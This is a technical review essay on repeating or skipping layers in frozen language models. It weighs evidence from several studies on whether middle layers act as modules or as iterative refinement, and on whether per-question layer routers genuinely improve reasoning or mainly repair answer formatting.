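LLM Circuit Finder, the source of the Phi-4 sweep, is a toolkit that began as an attempt to replicate Ng's method on two consumer graphics cards. Its most striking result is for Devstral-24B, a coding model from Mistral. *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, a summary of the project, reports that running layers 12 to 14 twice raised the model's logical deduction score from 0.22 to 0.76.

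The developer used 50 questions per task, so the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 38, which is too large a rise to be luck. It is less certain that the model reasoned better. The task asks for the order of five objects, and guessing among five options scores 0.20, about the same as the original 11 out of 50. A model of this size would be expected to do better than guess. It may have reasoned well but failed to give its answers in a form the marking program accepted, in which case the repeat could have fixed the format. Reading the 50 original answers would show whether this happened.

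The other gains were smaller. Correct answers rose from 24 to 32 in school mathematics and from 36 to 39 out of 50 on short programming tasks. The developer first reported that nothing had got worse, but according to the project summary, Devstral became worse at writing code and following instructions. The three-question gain in programming was evidently too small to show whether the change helped or hurt.

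In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the toolkit selected layers 7 to 9. Repeating them raised the score on a reasoning probe from 76% to 94%. These percentages match 13 and 16 correct answers out of 17, so the evidence for this block, too, appears to be a difference of three questions.

### Repeating only the attention part

Eyal and colleagues searched more systematically but repeated only the attention part of one layer at a time. They used four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and ten tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. Running an attention part in the first tenth of the stack one extra time raised scores by an average of 8.8%. Results were mixed in the middle layers, and scores more often fell in the late layers. Adding more copies soon stopped helping. In brief trials on two larger models, repeating the first layer's attention raised scores by an average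 of 8.4% on Pythia-6.9B and 6.8% on Llama 3.1 8B.

These are relative changes. Pythia-160M's score for finding the odd word out rose from 0.25 to 0.34, a relative gain of 36%. The task has only 86 questions, so the gain is about eight more correct answers. Half of the ten tasks have about 100 questions or fewer.

Eyal and colleagues also found that, on the odd-word task, the related words attended less to the odd one after the repeat. However, they examined only questions that the altered model got right and the original got wrong. To show that the change in attention causes the improvement, they would also need to check questions that the original got right and the altered model got wrong.

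Their second experiment is stronger evidence for the early layers. They added a small component that mixes the outputs of the original and repeated attention, and a new output part that gives the answer. They trained both on two sets of reading-comprehension questions and kept the rest of the model frozen. When the repeat was in an early layer, the component learned to rely almost entirely on the repeated output. It gave much less weight to repeats in deeper layers. This result doesn't depend on picking the version that happened to score best in a sweep. However, the new output part could adjust to the altered hidden states, which a fully frozen model couldn't do.

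### Where each search puts the block

Two other searches, one by Lys and colleagues and one in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), damp the repeat so that it changes the hidden state less. A third, in *From Growing to Looping* (2026), trains the model further with the loop in place. The table shows where each search found its most useful block.

| Search | Model | What runs again | Share of depth | Tasks |
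|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Qwen2-72B | Layers 45–51 | 56–65% | Arithmetic, emotion |
| Ng | Qwen3.5-27B | Layer 33, or blocks up to 26–33 | 41–53% | Arithmetic, emotion |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Layers 18–22 | 50–64% | MMLU-Pro, six subject areas |
| LLM Circuit Finder | Devstral-24B | Layers 12–14 | 30–38% | Logic, mathematics, code |
| LLM Circuit Finder | Phi-4 | Layers 6–10 | 15–28% | Small reasoning and mathematics probes |
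| LLM Circuit Finder | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Layers 7–9 | 11–16% | Small reasoning probe |
| Panuganti | Qwen2.5-7B | Layers 3–5 | 11–21% | Small reasoning, mathematics and emotion probes |
| Panuganti | Mistral-7B | Layers 2–4 | 6–16% | Small reasoning probe |
| Eyal and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1B | Attention part of one layer | First 10% | Ten BIG-bench tasks |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Layers 10–13, damped | 38–54% | WinoGrande |
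| Chen and colleagues | Several families | Usually four layers, damped | Centre at about 45–60% | Mostly multiple choice |
| *From Growing to Looping* | 24-layer model | Layers 8–11 or 12–15, with further training | 33–67% | Reasoning, mathematics |

The searches that tried repeating whole layers at every depth, with or without damping, found the useful block near the middle of the stack. The locations closest to the input come either from repeating attention alone, which is a different operation, or from small probes.

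Differences between models may explain some of the spread. Chen and colleagues found that the best block tends to be earlier in models with fewer than a billion parameters, which include three of the four Pythia models. But model differences can't explain the disagreement over Qwen3-8B, for which CircuitProbe predicts layers 8–10 and 33–35, while Westerhoff and colleagues' sweep found the best block at layers 18–22. CircuitProbe's early candidate begins shortly after the sharp edge at layer 6, so its stability score may be a reasonable detector of that edge rather than of blocks worth repeating.

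In searches on mathematics problems, Westerhoff and colleagues found that the most successful changes to Qwen3-8B affected many different blocks, and that each block helped with different questions. If so, the block that wins on a short probe also depends on which questions the probe happens to include. Small probes and chance are probably the main reason the exact layer numbers differ between searches. The better-tested searches point to the same broad region in the middle of the stack but give little support to any particular block within it.

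### What a reliable map would need

A block must be tested on questions that were not used to choose it. Westerhoff and colleagues tested paths that could skip layers as well as repeat them in this way. At each of five difficulty levels, they took 20 promising paths from their searches, used 250 mathematics questions to choose one, and tested it on 500 others. They did this for three runs of the search with different random seeds.

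Most of the gains disappeared. In Qwen3-8B, the chosen path's average score was within three points of the standard order at every level, sometimes above and sometimes below. Of the six models, only Qwen3-32B improved clearly, by as much as 17 points. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the altered model scored higher because it answered before a 50-token limit cut it off, not because it reasoned better. A reliable map therefore also needs tests with a different prompt and a longer answer limit to rule out such gains.

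The more blocks a researcher tests, the more questions each block needs. Suppose repeating a block changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions. With n questions, the standard error of the gain is about √(0.1/n). To keep the chance of any false discovery among 820 blocks at 5%, the researcher should accept only gains of at least 3.8 standard errors. For a gain of three percentage points to reach that threshold, each block needs about 1,600 questions, or 1.3 million answers in total. Even then, random error would push the measured gain below the threshold half the time when the true gain is three points.

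Using a small probe to shortlist five blocks, then testing only those on new questions, takes much less compute. The threshold falls to about 2.3 standard errors, which requires about 600 questions per block. The shortlist should include a few blocks of the same length from elsewhere in the stack, to show whether location matters. The most informative next step would be for two groups to sweep the same model with different questions, since no two searches in the table tested plain repeats of whole layers in the same model.

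## Separate modules or repeated refinement

Repeating a block of layers can raise accuracy even if the block isn't a module. A rival explanation is iterative refinement: the middle layers make a series of small corrections to one estimate of the next token, and running some of them again adds more corrections. If so, the block doesn't have to perform a complete operation, and exactly where it starts and ends matters little.

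### Refinement in image classifiers

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form for residual networks that classify images. Suppose a unit of the network adds F(h) to the hidden state h. If the addition is small, the loss L (the error that training reduces) becomes approximately

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h)

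Here ∇L(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes F(h) to point away from the gradient, and each unit then reduces the loss slightly. In the networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues trained, F(h) did point away from the gradient on average, most clearly in the later units. In two of their four designs, however, the first few units changed the hidden state by up to twice its length, and removing those units ruined the predictions. The researchers concluded that early units tend to build a new representation and later ones refine it.

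A specialised part that helps the network answer correctly also lowers the loss, so the downhill direction doesn't distinguish refinement from modules. A more informative test is whether a unit lowers the loss again when it runs a second time. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last unit of a 110-layer network 20 extra times. The hidden state grew out of control until they scaled down the unit's output. With scaling, accuracy on borderline images, where a small change in probability flips the answer, rose from 43% to 53%. The test set had only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images. The loss over the whole test set went up.

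They also trained networks in which the later units shared one set of weights. These did badly at first because applying the same weights repeatedly made the hidden state grow out of control. They then gave each use of the weights its own rescaling settings and made its initial output small. With these changes, a 110-layer shared network misclassified 6.62% of test images. An ordinary network with about as many weights misclassified 6.99%, and an ordinary 110-layer network with three times as many misclassified 6.13%. One set of weights can therefore serve for many refinement steps if training keeps the hidden state from growing too large.

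*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as further support for refinement. In self-repair, later layers partly correct the error caused by removing a layer. But this would also happen if the later layers duplicated some of the removed layer's work.

### A block as one step of a differential equation

Chen and colleagues use a differential equation to work out how strongly a repeated block should act. If g(x) is the output of a block that receives the hidden state x, and F(x) is everything the block adds, then

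g(x) = x + F(x)

The differential equation dx/dt = F(x) gives the rate at which x changes at every point. Euler's method follows such an equation approximately, by assuming that the rate stays constant for a short time h:

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h F(x(t))

With h = 1, this is the formula for the block, so one run takes the hidden state from time 0 to time 1. A second run at full strength takes it to time 2. The later layers learned to work with hidden states from time 1, so the repeat overshoots. To run the block K times and still finish at time 1, each run should add only 1/K of its usual output:

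x_(k+1) = x_k + (1/K) F(x_k)

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the hidden state be a single number x that starts at 0, and let the block add F(x) = 0.2(10 − x), which moves x a fifth of the remaining distance to 10.

| Method | Last step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 0 + 0.2 × 10 | 2 |
| Two runs at full strength | 2 + 0.2 × 8 | 3.6 |
| Two runs at half strength | 1 + 0.1 × 9 | 1.9 |
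| Exact solution at time 1 | 10 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) | 1.81 |

The later layers expect 2. Two full runs miss this by 1.6, and two half-strength runs miss it by only 0.1.

However, damping also removes the extra refinement. If the right answer is 10, a second full run brings the estimate closer to 10. Two half-strength runs leave the estimate slightly further from 10 than a single ordinary run, because they follow the same curve more accurately but go no further along it. So an improvement from damped runs is not evidence that the model benefits from more correction steps.

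It is also unclear why following the curve more accurately should help, since the later layers were trained on 2, not 1.81. Any function can be written as x + F(x), so the formula isn't evidence that a transformer follows a differential equation. In a tiny network that Chen and colleagues trained as an illustration, the error was 0.015 with one ordinary run, 0.36 with two damped runs and 2.88 with two full runs. The two damped runs did much better than the two full runs, but their error was still 24 times that of the unaltered network.

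### Damped loops in seven model families

Chen and colleagues tested the method on frozen models from seven families, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. They usually loop four layers near the middle. In the version they recommend, the model averages the result of the damped runs with the block's ordinary output. With two runs this gives

x + 0.75 F(x) + 0.25 F(x + 0.5 F(x))

so three quarters of what the block adds is the same as in the unaltered model. In the one-dimensional example the result is 1.95.

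Some of the models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. When a whole block is repeated, the router may send a token to different networks on each pass, so for these models Chen and colleagues generally recommend running each layer several times before moving to the next. On ARC-Challenge, this turned a loss of 1.45 points into a gain of 0.51 for Moonlight-16B.

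They report that repeating a block without damping usually hurts, but the effect depends on the number of runs. Running a block of Qwen3-0.6B four times without damping raised perplexity on a word-prediction test from about 13 to 1,054. Running layers 12 to 15 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base twice without damping raised its average score on 16 tasks by 0.51 points, compared with 0.55 points for two damped runs. Damping prevents collapse over many runs but makes little difference to a single repeat, which is what Ng used.

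The collapse is also a problem for the simplest version of refinement. In the one-dimensional example, each correction is smaller than the last and the estimate settles at 10. If real blocks worked like this, extra runs would soon have little effect. Instead, they move the hidden state further and further from what the later layers can use. One more pass through a block may improve the estimate, but the block does not reliably stop changing it once it is good enough.

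The differential equation doesn't explain the gains either. If the gains came from following the curve more accurately, better numerical methods should increase them. Chen and colleagues tried three standard methods (midpoint, Heun and fourth-order Runge–Kutta) on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All three scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below the simple damped method and slightly below the unaltered model.

### How Chen and colleagues chose their settings

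Scores rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, changed by less than that in 12 and fell in 6. The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 57.14% to 59.79%.

The paper's main text states that one recipe worked for every combination of model and benchmark without individual tuning. Its appendix contradicts this. It describes a search over 16 settings for each reported result, about 720 combinations in total, and lists the best settings found for each. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the best layers were 15 to 18 on MMLU-Pro but 11 to 14 on a medical exam.

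Chen and colleagues first scored candidates on the average of 16 tasks, then kept only those that did not lower the MMLU score. This check excluded two blocks that had gained 0.92 and 1.33 points on the 16 tasks but lost 1.38 and 1.21 points on MMLU. The final choice still depended on the benchmark, so the reported gains are probably too high.

How much this matters depends on the size of the test. If a loop changes whether the answer is right on 20% of questions, the standard error of the gain is about 0.4 points on the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro and 2.1 points on the 448 of GPQA-Main. The 2.64-point gain on MMLU-Pro is too large to be luck, though it fell to 1.00 when the model stored information from after the loop, instead of from before it, for later tokens to attend to. The 2.01-point gain on GPQA-Main is only nine more correct answers, and the best of 16 settings with no real effect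 could easily do as well.

In one check, Chen and colleagues fixed the settings in advance and looped layers 22 to 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model they hadn't used to develop the recipe. The largest gain was 1.14 points on CommonsenseQA, and most others were below half a point. This is better evidence than the tuned results, but it is incomplete because they ran 19 tasks and published only the results where at least one of two settings helped. The main table also omits a loss of 1.51 points on GPQA-Diamond, which appears in the appendix.

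An independent test found no clear benefit. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added a training-free loop to Qwen3-8B and chose its position using held-out reasoning text instead of benchmark scores. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school mathematics and from 76.0% to 76.6% on harder problems, but neither gain was statistically significant. They also found that many loops lowered perplexity only by making an overconfident model less certain, which might explain why perplexity improved in some of Chen and colleagues' models.

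The evidence supports a broad preference for the middle of the stack, but the exact depth is uncertain too. In seven of nine models, the best block was centred between 45% and 60% of the way through the stack. But the standard search covered only centres between 40% and 70%, so a random choice would fall in the preferred band half the time. When Chen and colleagues tried more positions in the two smallest Qwen3 base models, the best blocks on the 16 tasks were centred at 30% and 34%. These were the two blocks that failed on MMLU.

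### Averaging with the standard run

Lys and colleagues use a different kind of damping. They take the hidden state h⁽⁰⁾ from the standard run, pass it through the block again, and average all the states so far. After t repeats, the result is

(h⁽⁰⁾ + h⁽¹⁾ + … + h⁽ᵗ⁾) / (t + 1)

where h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the block's output on the i-th repeat. They also tried two other weightings, one that always gives the standard state a fixed share and one that favours states similar to it. The plain average generally worked best.

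In the one-dimensional example, one repeat with Lys and colleagues' method gives (2 + 3.6)/2 = 2.8, which is more than the 2 that the later layers normally receive. Chen and colleagues' method gives slightly less than 2. In general, only Lys and colleagues' method tests whether more refinement helps, because it adds about one and a half times the block's usual output, while Chen and colleagues' method adds about the usual amount.

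The gains were small. On Gemma 2 9B, averaging raised the score by 0.06 points in school mathematics, 0.25 on MMLU and 0.34 on ARC-Challenge. Llama 3 8B improved on some tests and worsened on others. The largest gain was 1.36 points, for Gemma 2 2B in school mathematics with the fixed-share weighting, and the standard error of each score was about 1.2 points. The block for each model was chosen using only WinoGrande, so that choice could have inflated only the WinoGrande scores. Choosing among three weightings could have inflated the scores on any of the tests.

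The comparison with random noise is more informative than the gains. Across 17 combinations of model and benchmark, plain averaging scored higher than noise of the same size in 14, the same in two and lower in one. The combinations share models, and WinoGrande was also used for selection, so these are not 17 independent tests. Even so, the result suggests that the effect depends on the direction of the repeated update, not just on disturbing the model.

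### What each explanation predicts

A third possibility is redundancy, meaning that the middle layers do so little, or overlap so much, that repeating them is harmless. Apparent gains would then come from chance, a change in answer format or lower confidence. The table compares the three explanations.

| Test | Discrete modules | Refinement | Mere redundancy | What the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
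| Repeat one layer | No gain, because the operation is incomplete | Small gain | No real gain | Refinement, weakly |
| Move the block's edges | Gain disappears | Gain changes gradually | No consistent effect | Refinement or redundancy |
| Damp the repeat | Gain shrinks | Less harm over many runs | Score returns to the baseline | Less harm over many runs, as refinement predicts |
| Change the order of layers | Large loss | Small loss | Almost no loss | Between modules and refinement, depending on the task |
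| Compare tasks | Each block helps one ability | One block helps many tasks | No stable pattern | Unsettled |

Ng's result for a single layer, layer 33 of Qwen3.5-27B, is evidence against the idea that modules work only as a whole. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, running layer 14 again with damping raised the 16-task average by 0.18 points, which is too small a gain to add much evidence.

The evidence on edges is stronger. Panuganti claims that moving a block by one layer removes the gain, but the supporting tests used very few questions. Chen and colleagues tried damped repeats of 16 four-layer blocks in Qwen3-4B-Base, and 13 of the repeats beat the unaltered model. These 13 blocks lay between 19% and 83% of the way through the stack. If only one or two blocks were complete operations, most of the others should have failed. However, damped repeats change the model so little that they might not reveal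 a sharp edge.

One of their results fits separate modules better than repeated refinement. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, widening the looped block from four layers to six turned a gain of 0.55 points into a loss of 0.82. But refinement can also explain this, because a longer block creates a larger mismatch where it starts again.

Damping also makes it hard to test whether the order of layers matters. In the same model, two damped passes through a whole block gained 0.51 points, and running each layer twice before moving on gained 0.75. That both arrangements helped is only weak evidence against a fixed sequence of operations. If each run changes the hidden state only slightly, every layer receives nearly the same input in both arrangements, so the two should give similar results even in a modular model. Sun and colleagues reordered layers without damping and found that order matters more for arithmetic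 than for common sense.

It is easy to read too much into results on individual tasks. Chen and colleagues report that gains concentrate in hard scientific subjects, including a rise of 5.88 points in college physics on MMLU. That rise is about six more correct answers and is the largest among the 57 subjects, while the overall score fell by 0.11 points. Chance alone would produce a few gains of this size. Ng's blocks improved performance on both arithmetic and emotion tasks, which is consistent with repeated refinement, but Westerhoff and colleagues found that different blocks helped with different mathematics questions.

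### Refinement by specialised layers

A model can have both separate modules and repeated refinement. The first layers may convert tokens into a form the rest of the model uses, and the middle layers may then refine it. A single refinement step may also need several layers that do different things. *From Growing to Looping* describes models in which this seems to happen. Some ran a four-layer block repeatedly during training. Others, called depth-grown models, started with few layers and gained more during training by copying existing ones in the middle. The copies could then change independently.

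In both kinds of model, the size of attention's contribution rises and falls in a four-layer cycle. Each group of four also contains a layer that draws on the output of many earlier layers. The groups do similar work, but the layers within a group are not interchangeable. Repeating a middle block of a depth-grown model at inference as much as doubled its accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks, although the model was never trained with a loop. One reason may be that the block's neighbours began as copies of its own layers, so its output resembles the input it was trained to process.

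Ordinary models might contain weaker versions of such groups. To find out, a researcher could compare three versions of a repeat for every block of one to eight layers in the middle of a model. The first runs the block twice in order (4 5 6 4 5 6), the second runs each layer twice before moving on (4 4 5 5 6 6), and the third replaces the effect of the repeat with noise of the same size. The second pass should run at several strengths, including full strength, because weak repeats hide the effect of order. The tests should cover at least two unrelated abilities and use different questions to choose the blocks and to measure the gains.

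If the model has modules, the first version should clearly beat the second, but only for particular blocks and tasks, and moving a block's edges by one layer should remove the gain. If the layers perform repeated refinement, the first two versions should both beat noise over a wide range of positions, and the gains should change smoothly as the edges move. If the layers are merely redundant, neither version should beat noise on new questions. Running the same experiment on a depth-grown model, where the four-layer groups are known in advance, would show whether the method can detect such edges.

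## Choosing which layers to run for each question

Most of the experiments so far use one path for every question. But if a model's layers are reusable parts, different questions might need different arrangements of them. In a July 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues searched for a separate "chain of layers" for each question. For more than 75% of the questions a model already answered correctly, they found a shorter path that still worked, and for more than 60% of those it got wrong, they found a path that corrected the answer. In a 2026 paper, they call the paths "programs of layers" and add a router, a small network that predicts a path from the question alone.

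### Searching with the answer key

Li and colleagues searched for paths in four frozen models using DART-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They prompted each model for the final answer without working and limited its answer to 50 tokens.

The search starts from the standard order and edits it. Each edit either removes a block of up to four layers or repeats one. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so Li and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The standard order is the root of the tree, and each branch adds one edit. The search repeats four steps:

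1. Selection: starting at the root, follow the highest-scoring branch at each fork.
2. Expansion: add a new edit to the path at the end of that branch.
3. Simulation: run the model along the new path. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Backpropagation: add the reward to the total of every path along the branch.

The score that guides the selection is

score(π) = R/v + c √(ln V / v) − λ |π|/D

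Here v is the number of rounds that have passed through path π, R is the total reward from those rounds, and V is the number of rounds so far. |π| is the number of layer runs in the path, and D is the number of layers in the model. The first term favours paths that have led to right answers, the second favours paths the search has rarely tried, and the third penalises long paths. Westerhoff and colleagues report c = √2 and λ = 5.

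Suppose that after 100 rounds on a 36-layer model, the search is choosing between two branches. Branch A has 38 layer runs and has given 15 right answers in 25 rounds. Branch B has 34 layer runs and has given one right answer in 4 rounds. A scores 0.60 + 0.61 − 5.28 = −4.07 and B scores 0.25 + 1.52 − 4.72 = −2.95, so the search follows B, although A has a much higher success rate. With these settings, removing seven layer runs raises a branch's score almost as much as going from no right answers to all right answers, so the search spends much of its time on short paths.

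### What the two searches found

Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study on six models, including the original four. They reimplemented the search from its published description because Li and colleagues had not yet released their code. The search tested about 200 paths for each of 10,000 questions, and they ran it three times. The questions came from DART-Math's competition problems and the easier GSM8K.

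The table shows the percentage of questions for which each team found at least one path that leads Qwen3-8B to the right answer. The teams used different questions, so only the general pattern can be compared between them.

| Paths allowed | Li, easiest level | Li, hardest level | Westerhoff, easiest level | Westerhoff, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard order only | 42.3 | 8.6 | 48.6 | 11.2 |
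| Skips | 67.1 | 18.7 | 66.7 | 25.1 |
| Repeats | 70.3 | 22.5 | 83.5 | 40.4 |
| Skips and repeats | 92.4 | 44.2 | 88.5 | 46.7 |

Both teams report that repeating layers helps more than skipping them, and that combining the two helps most. In Westerhoff and colleagues' count, the combination can't score lower than skips or repeats alone, because it includes every question that either one solves. The definition therefore partly determines the ranking, but the size of the increase is informative.

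Li and colleagues also found that 71.9% of the questions a model already answered correctly had a shorter path that also gave the correct answer, and that a shorter path corrected 34.0% of the wrong answers. They conclude that models often do more computation than a question requires. Westerhoff and colleagues likewise found shorter paths for most solved questions in five of their six models. But the length penalty directs the search towards short paths, and only one of the many paths tried has to give the right answer. Showing that the omitted layers were unnecessary would require identifying the short path before knowing the answer.

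Harder questions more often needed a repeat, meaning the search found no working path without one. In Qwen3-8B, the share of solvable questions that needed a repeat rose by about 30 percentage points from the easiest level to the hardest. Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite trend in Westerhoff and colleagues' main experiment, mostly because the mix of competition and school problems varied by difficulty level.

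The length of the edited blocks is weak evidence about the size of any modules, because it depends on the search. Li and colleagues report that 57.7% of the blocks in working paths contain a single layer. With Westerhoff and colleagues' search, the share was between 21 and 46%, depending on the model. When they ran the original search on the original kind of questions, it rose to between 70 and 81%. They attribute this to the released code, which allows edits of several layers only at the root of the tree.

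### Why 88.5% is not an accuracy

For Qwen3-8B at the easiest level, Westerhoff and colleagues' search solved 88.5% of the questions. This is an oracle score, which counts every question that the model gets right at least once in about 200 attempts. The standard order, with a single answer per question, gets 48.2% of the test questions right. (The 48.6% in the table is for the full set of questions that the search used.)

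A tiny chance of success on each attempt is enough to produce such a figure. If every altered path independently had a probability p of giving the right answer, the probability that at least one of k paths succeeded would be

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The search corrected about 78% of the questions that the standard order got wrong. With 200 attempts, this formula gives 78% when p is only 0.75%, so an altered model could be wrong more than 99% of the time and still produce a high oracle score. The 0.75% isn't an estimate of how well the paths work, because real paths are not independent and questions differ in difficulty.

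The fair baseline is to give the unaltered model the same number of attempts. Language models usually sample each token, meaning they choose it at random according to its probability, so repeating a question can produce different answers. Sampling also benefits from repeated attempts and an answer key, but it leaves the layers in their usual order, so any advantage over sampling with the same number of attempts must come from changing the path.

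Westerhoff and colleagues made this comparison with a fixed list of paths. For each model and level, they ranked the paths by how many questions they solved during the search and tried the best ones on every question. A list of 100 paths solved 72% of the questions on average, compared with 28% for the standard order. When they ranked the paths on one set of questions and tested the list on another, it still solved 71%, so overfitting to particular questions doesn't explain the result.

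These figures still require an answer key to pick the right answer out of 100. With only five attempts each, the best five paths solved 43% of the test questions and five sampled answers solved 37%. A single answer in the standard order was right 28% of the time, so the menu gained 15 points, and sampling gained nine without changing the path. The remaining six points are evidence that changing the path produces a more useful variety of answers than sampling does. However, the menu had an advantage because Westerhoff and colleagues used 1,500 questions with known answers to choose its paths, while for sampling they chose only among three temperatures, which control how random the answers are.

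Neither team sampled more than five answers per question, so the 88.5% has no matching baseline. A matching baseline would require sampling about 200 answers per question from the unaltered model and counting how many questions it solved at least once.

### A router that predicts the path

The search is also slow. Li and colleagues say the full search took about a day on 32 data-centre graphics processors. They therefore trained a router to predict a path without seeing the answer. A frozen embedding model first turns each token of the question into a vector. The router has one learned vector for each layer of the language model, and uses attention to combine each of these with information from the question. A small transformer then lets the prediction for each layer depend on the predictions for the others.

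For every layer, the router outputs the probability that a new block starts there and a score for each of three operations: skip, keep (run once) and repeat (run twice). To turn these outputs into a path, Li and colleagues start a new block wherever the probability is at least 0.5 and split any block longer than four layers. A beam search then ranks combinations of operations, and the language model runs the highest-ranked path.

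The training examples are working paths from the tree search. Training minimises

L = L_boundaries + L_operations

where the two terms measure how poorly the router predicts where the blocks start and which operation each block gets. The router has only about 2.1 million parameters, and choosing a path takes less than 1% of the time of one run through the model.

*Dr.LLM* (2025) describes a closely related method that also learns from a tree search, but decides separately for each layer whether to skip, run or repeat it. It can run layer 4 twice and then layer 5 twice, but it can't run layers 4 and 5 in order and then return to layer 4. Li and colleagues' router can do this, so in principle it could reuse a module that spans several layers.

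Li and colleagues report that their router improved accuracy on all four models. On Llama 3.2 3B at the easiest level, it raised accuracy from 51.1% to 54.6%, a gain of five correct answers on a test set of 141 questions. With five attempts per question, the router's paths averaged 51.2% over the five levels, compared with 43.8% for sampling. An earlier version of the paper had duplicate questions in its data. Li and colleagues removed them and repeated these tests, and say their conclusions did not change.

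### Repairing the answer format

Westerhoff and colleagues traced the router's gains in their reproduction to the prompt, which includes an instruction to put the answer in a box and an example box containing the word ANSWER. On the questions they used, Qwen3-8B copied this placeholder 44% of the time instead of giving an answer. Qwen2.5-3B usually started explaining its reasoning and ran out of tokens before it reached the box. The marking program counts both as wrong, even if the model could have solved the problem.

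They fixed most of these failures by adding the question "What is 1+1?" to the prompt as a worked example, with the answer 2 in a box. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy Li and colleagues report at the easiest level. The last column comes from Westerhoff and colleagues' reconstruction of the original test set, with the layers in their standard order.

| Model | Standard order, as reported | Router, as reported | Standard order with worked example |
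|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 61.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 48.2 | 53.9 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.1 | 54.6 | 51.8 |

For the first two models, one trivial example helps more than the router does. The other two almost always follow the format, and with the example they score lower than the router's reported score.

Westerhoff and colleagues also trained the router themselves, using the original prompt and search. They again compared it with a single fixed path for each level, chosen on separate questions. The next table shows the change in accuracy at the easiest level, in percentage points, as a range over three runs of the search.

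| Model | Standard order | Change with router | Change with fixed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | −6.9 to +1.6 | +6.7 to +9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.9 | +1.1 to +7.4 | +34.3 to +43.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 38.2 | −18.9 to −5.5 | −1.6 to +0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.8 | −2.7 to −0.5 | −9.2 to −6.5 |

The router helped only the two models that often failed to follow the format, and the fixed path helped them more. All the gains came from questions where the standard order had produced a placeholder or no box. Once the prompt included the worked example, neither the router nor the fixed path improved any of the four models. If the router had learned to match paths to questions, it should have outperformed the fixed path, which is the same for every question.

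Li and colleagues also reported that a router trained on mathematics improves results in other subjects, but these tests have similar problems. They report that the router raised Qwen2.5-3B from 49.5% to 78.1% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the unaltered model scores 0.4% with the original prompt and a 50-token limit, but 89.8% if it can write 512 tokens. The longer limit also gives the model room to reason, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison with the router, but it does show that the low scores understate what the model can do.

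Li and colleagues also tested MindSkip, which only skips layers. It cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the simple word problems in ASDiv from 78.4% to 9.0%, yet raised its score on MMLU-Pro physics questions from 19.0% to 47.7%, above the router's 39.0%. A model that can no longer solve most simple word problems is unlikely to have become better at physics. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, and its scores probably depend on how the model selects or writes the letter of an option, so the router's gains on it are poor evidence of better reasoning.

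Format repair doesn't explain everything that Li and colleagues reported. Westerhoff and colleagues could not reproduce the gains on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Llama 3.2 3B with any method they tried, though they acknowledge that their reconstructed data may not exactly match the original.

### Why the router returns to the standard order

When Westerhoff and colleagues trained the router on the results of their own search, with the worked example in the prompt, its first choice was the standard order for every test question on all six models, even though that order makes up only 2 to 7% of the training paths. This happens because each path changes only a few layers, so 80 to 90% of the layer labels are "keep".

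Suppose three paths answer a question correctly. One skips layer 10, another repeats layer 15, and the third skips layer 20. At each of these layers, the other two paths keep the layer as is, and all three paths keep every other layer. A router that predicts the most common operation at each layer will therefore keep every layer, which gives the standard order, even if that order gives the wrong answer to this question.

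The router trained on the original search didn't usually collapse in this way, because that search restarts from the same random seed for every question and so tries much the same edits each time. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a single path worked for 60.7% of the questions with the shared seed. With a different seed for each question, the most common working path worked for only 0.9%. A few edits therefore dominate the original training data, and the router mostly alternates between the standard order and one particular edit.

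Forcing the router to make more changes did not help. On Qwen3-8B at the easiest level, Westerhoff and colleagues penalised it for predicting "keep" too often. With the strongest penalty, it corrected six wrong answers and made 43 right ones wrong. When they instead gave more weight to the rarer operations, the router corrected four answers and made 102 wrong at the most extreme setting.

The router's lower-ranked suggestions were more useful. For the same model and level, at least one of its top five paths gave the right answer on 60.5% of the questions, while at least one of five sampled answers was right on 54.0%. But across all the questions at any one level, the top-five lists contained at most 26 different paths. The router had learned a small set of paths that work fairly well for many questions, but it couldn't pick the one a particular question needed.

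One possible reason is that it trains only on paths that worked, so nothing teaches it to avoid those that fail. *Block-Level Recursion* (2026), a workshop paper, describes a router that learns from the results of every available route. It reports that one fixed block captures a substantial part of the possible gain and that the router adds more. With this router, a frozen Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters reportedly beats the standard 7-billion-parameter version. If that result holds with a worked example in the prompt and a generous limit on answer length, it would be much better evidence for choosing a path per question than Li and colleagues' results.

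### Reusable parts or small nudges

The searches show that a frozen model has many alternative paths that lead to right answers. This could mean that its layers are modules and the searches found the right combination for each question. Or the changes could disturb the computation, so that the model gives various plausible answers, one of which is sometimes right.

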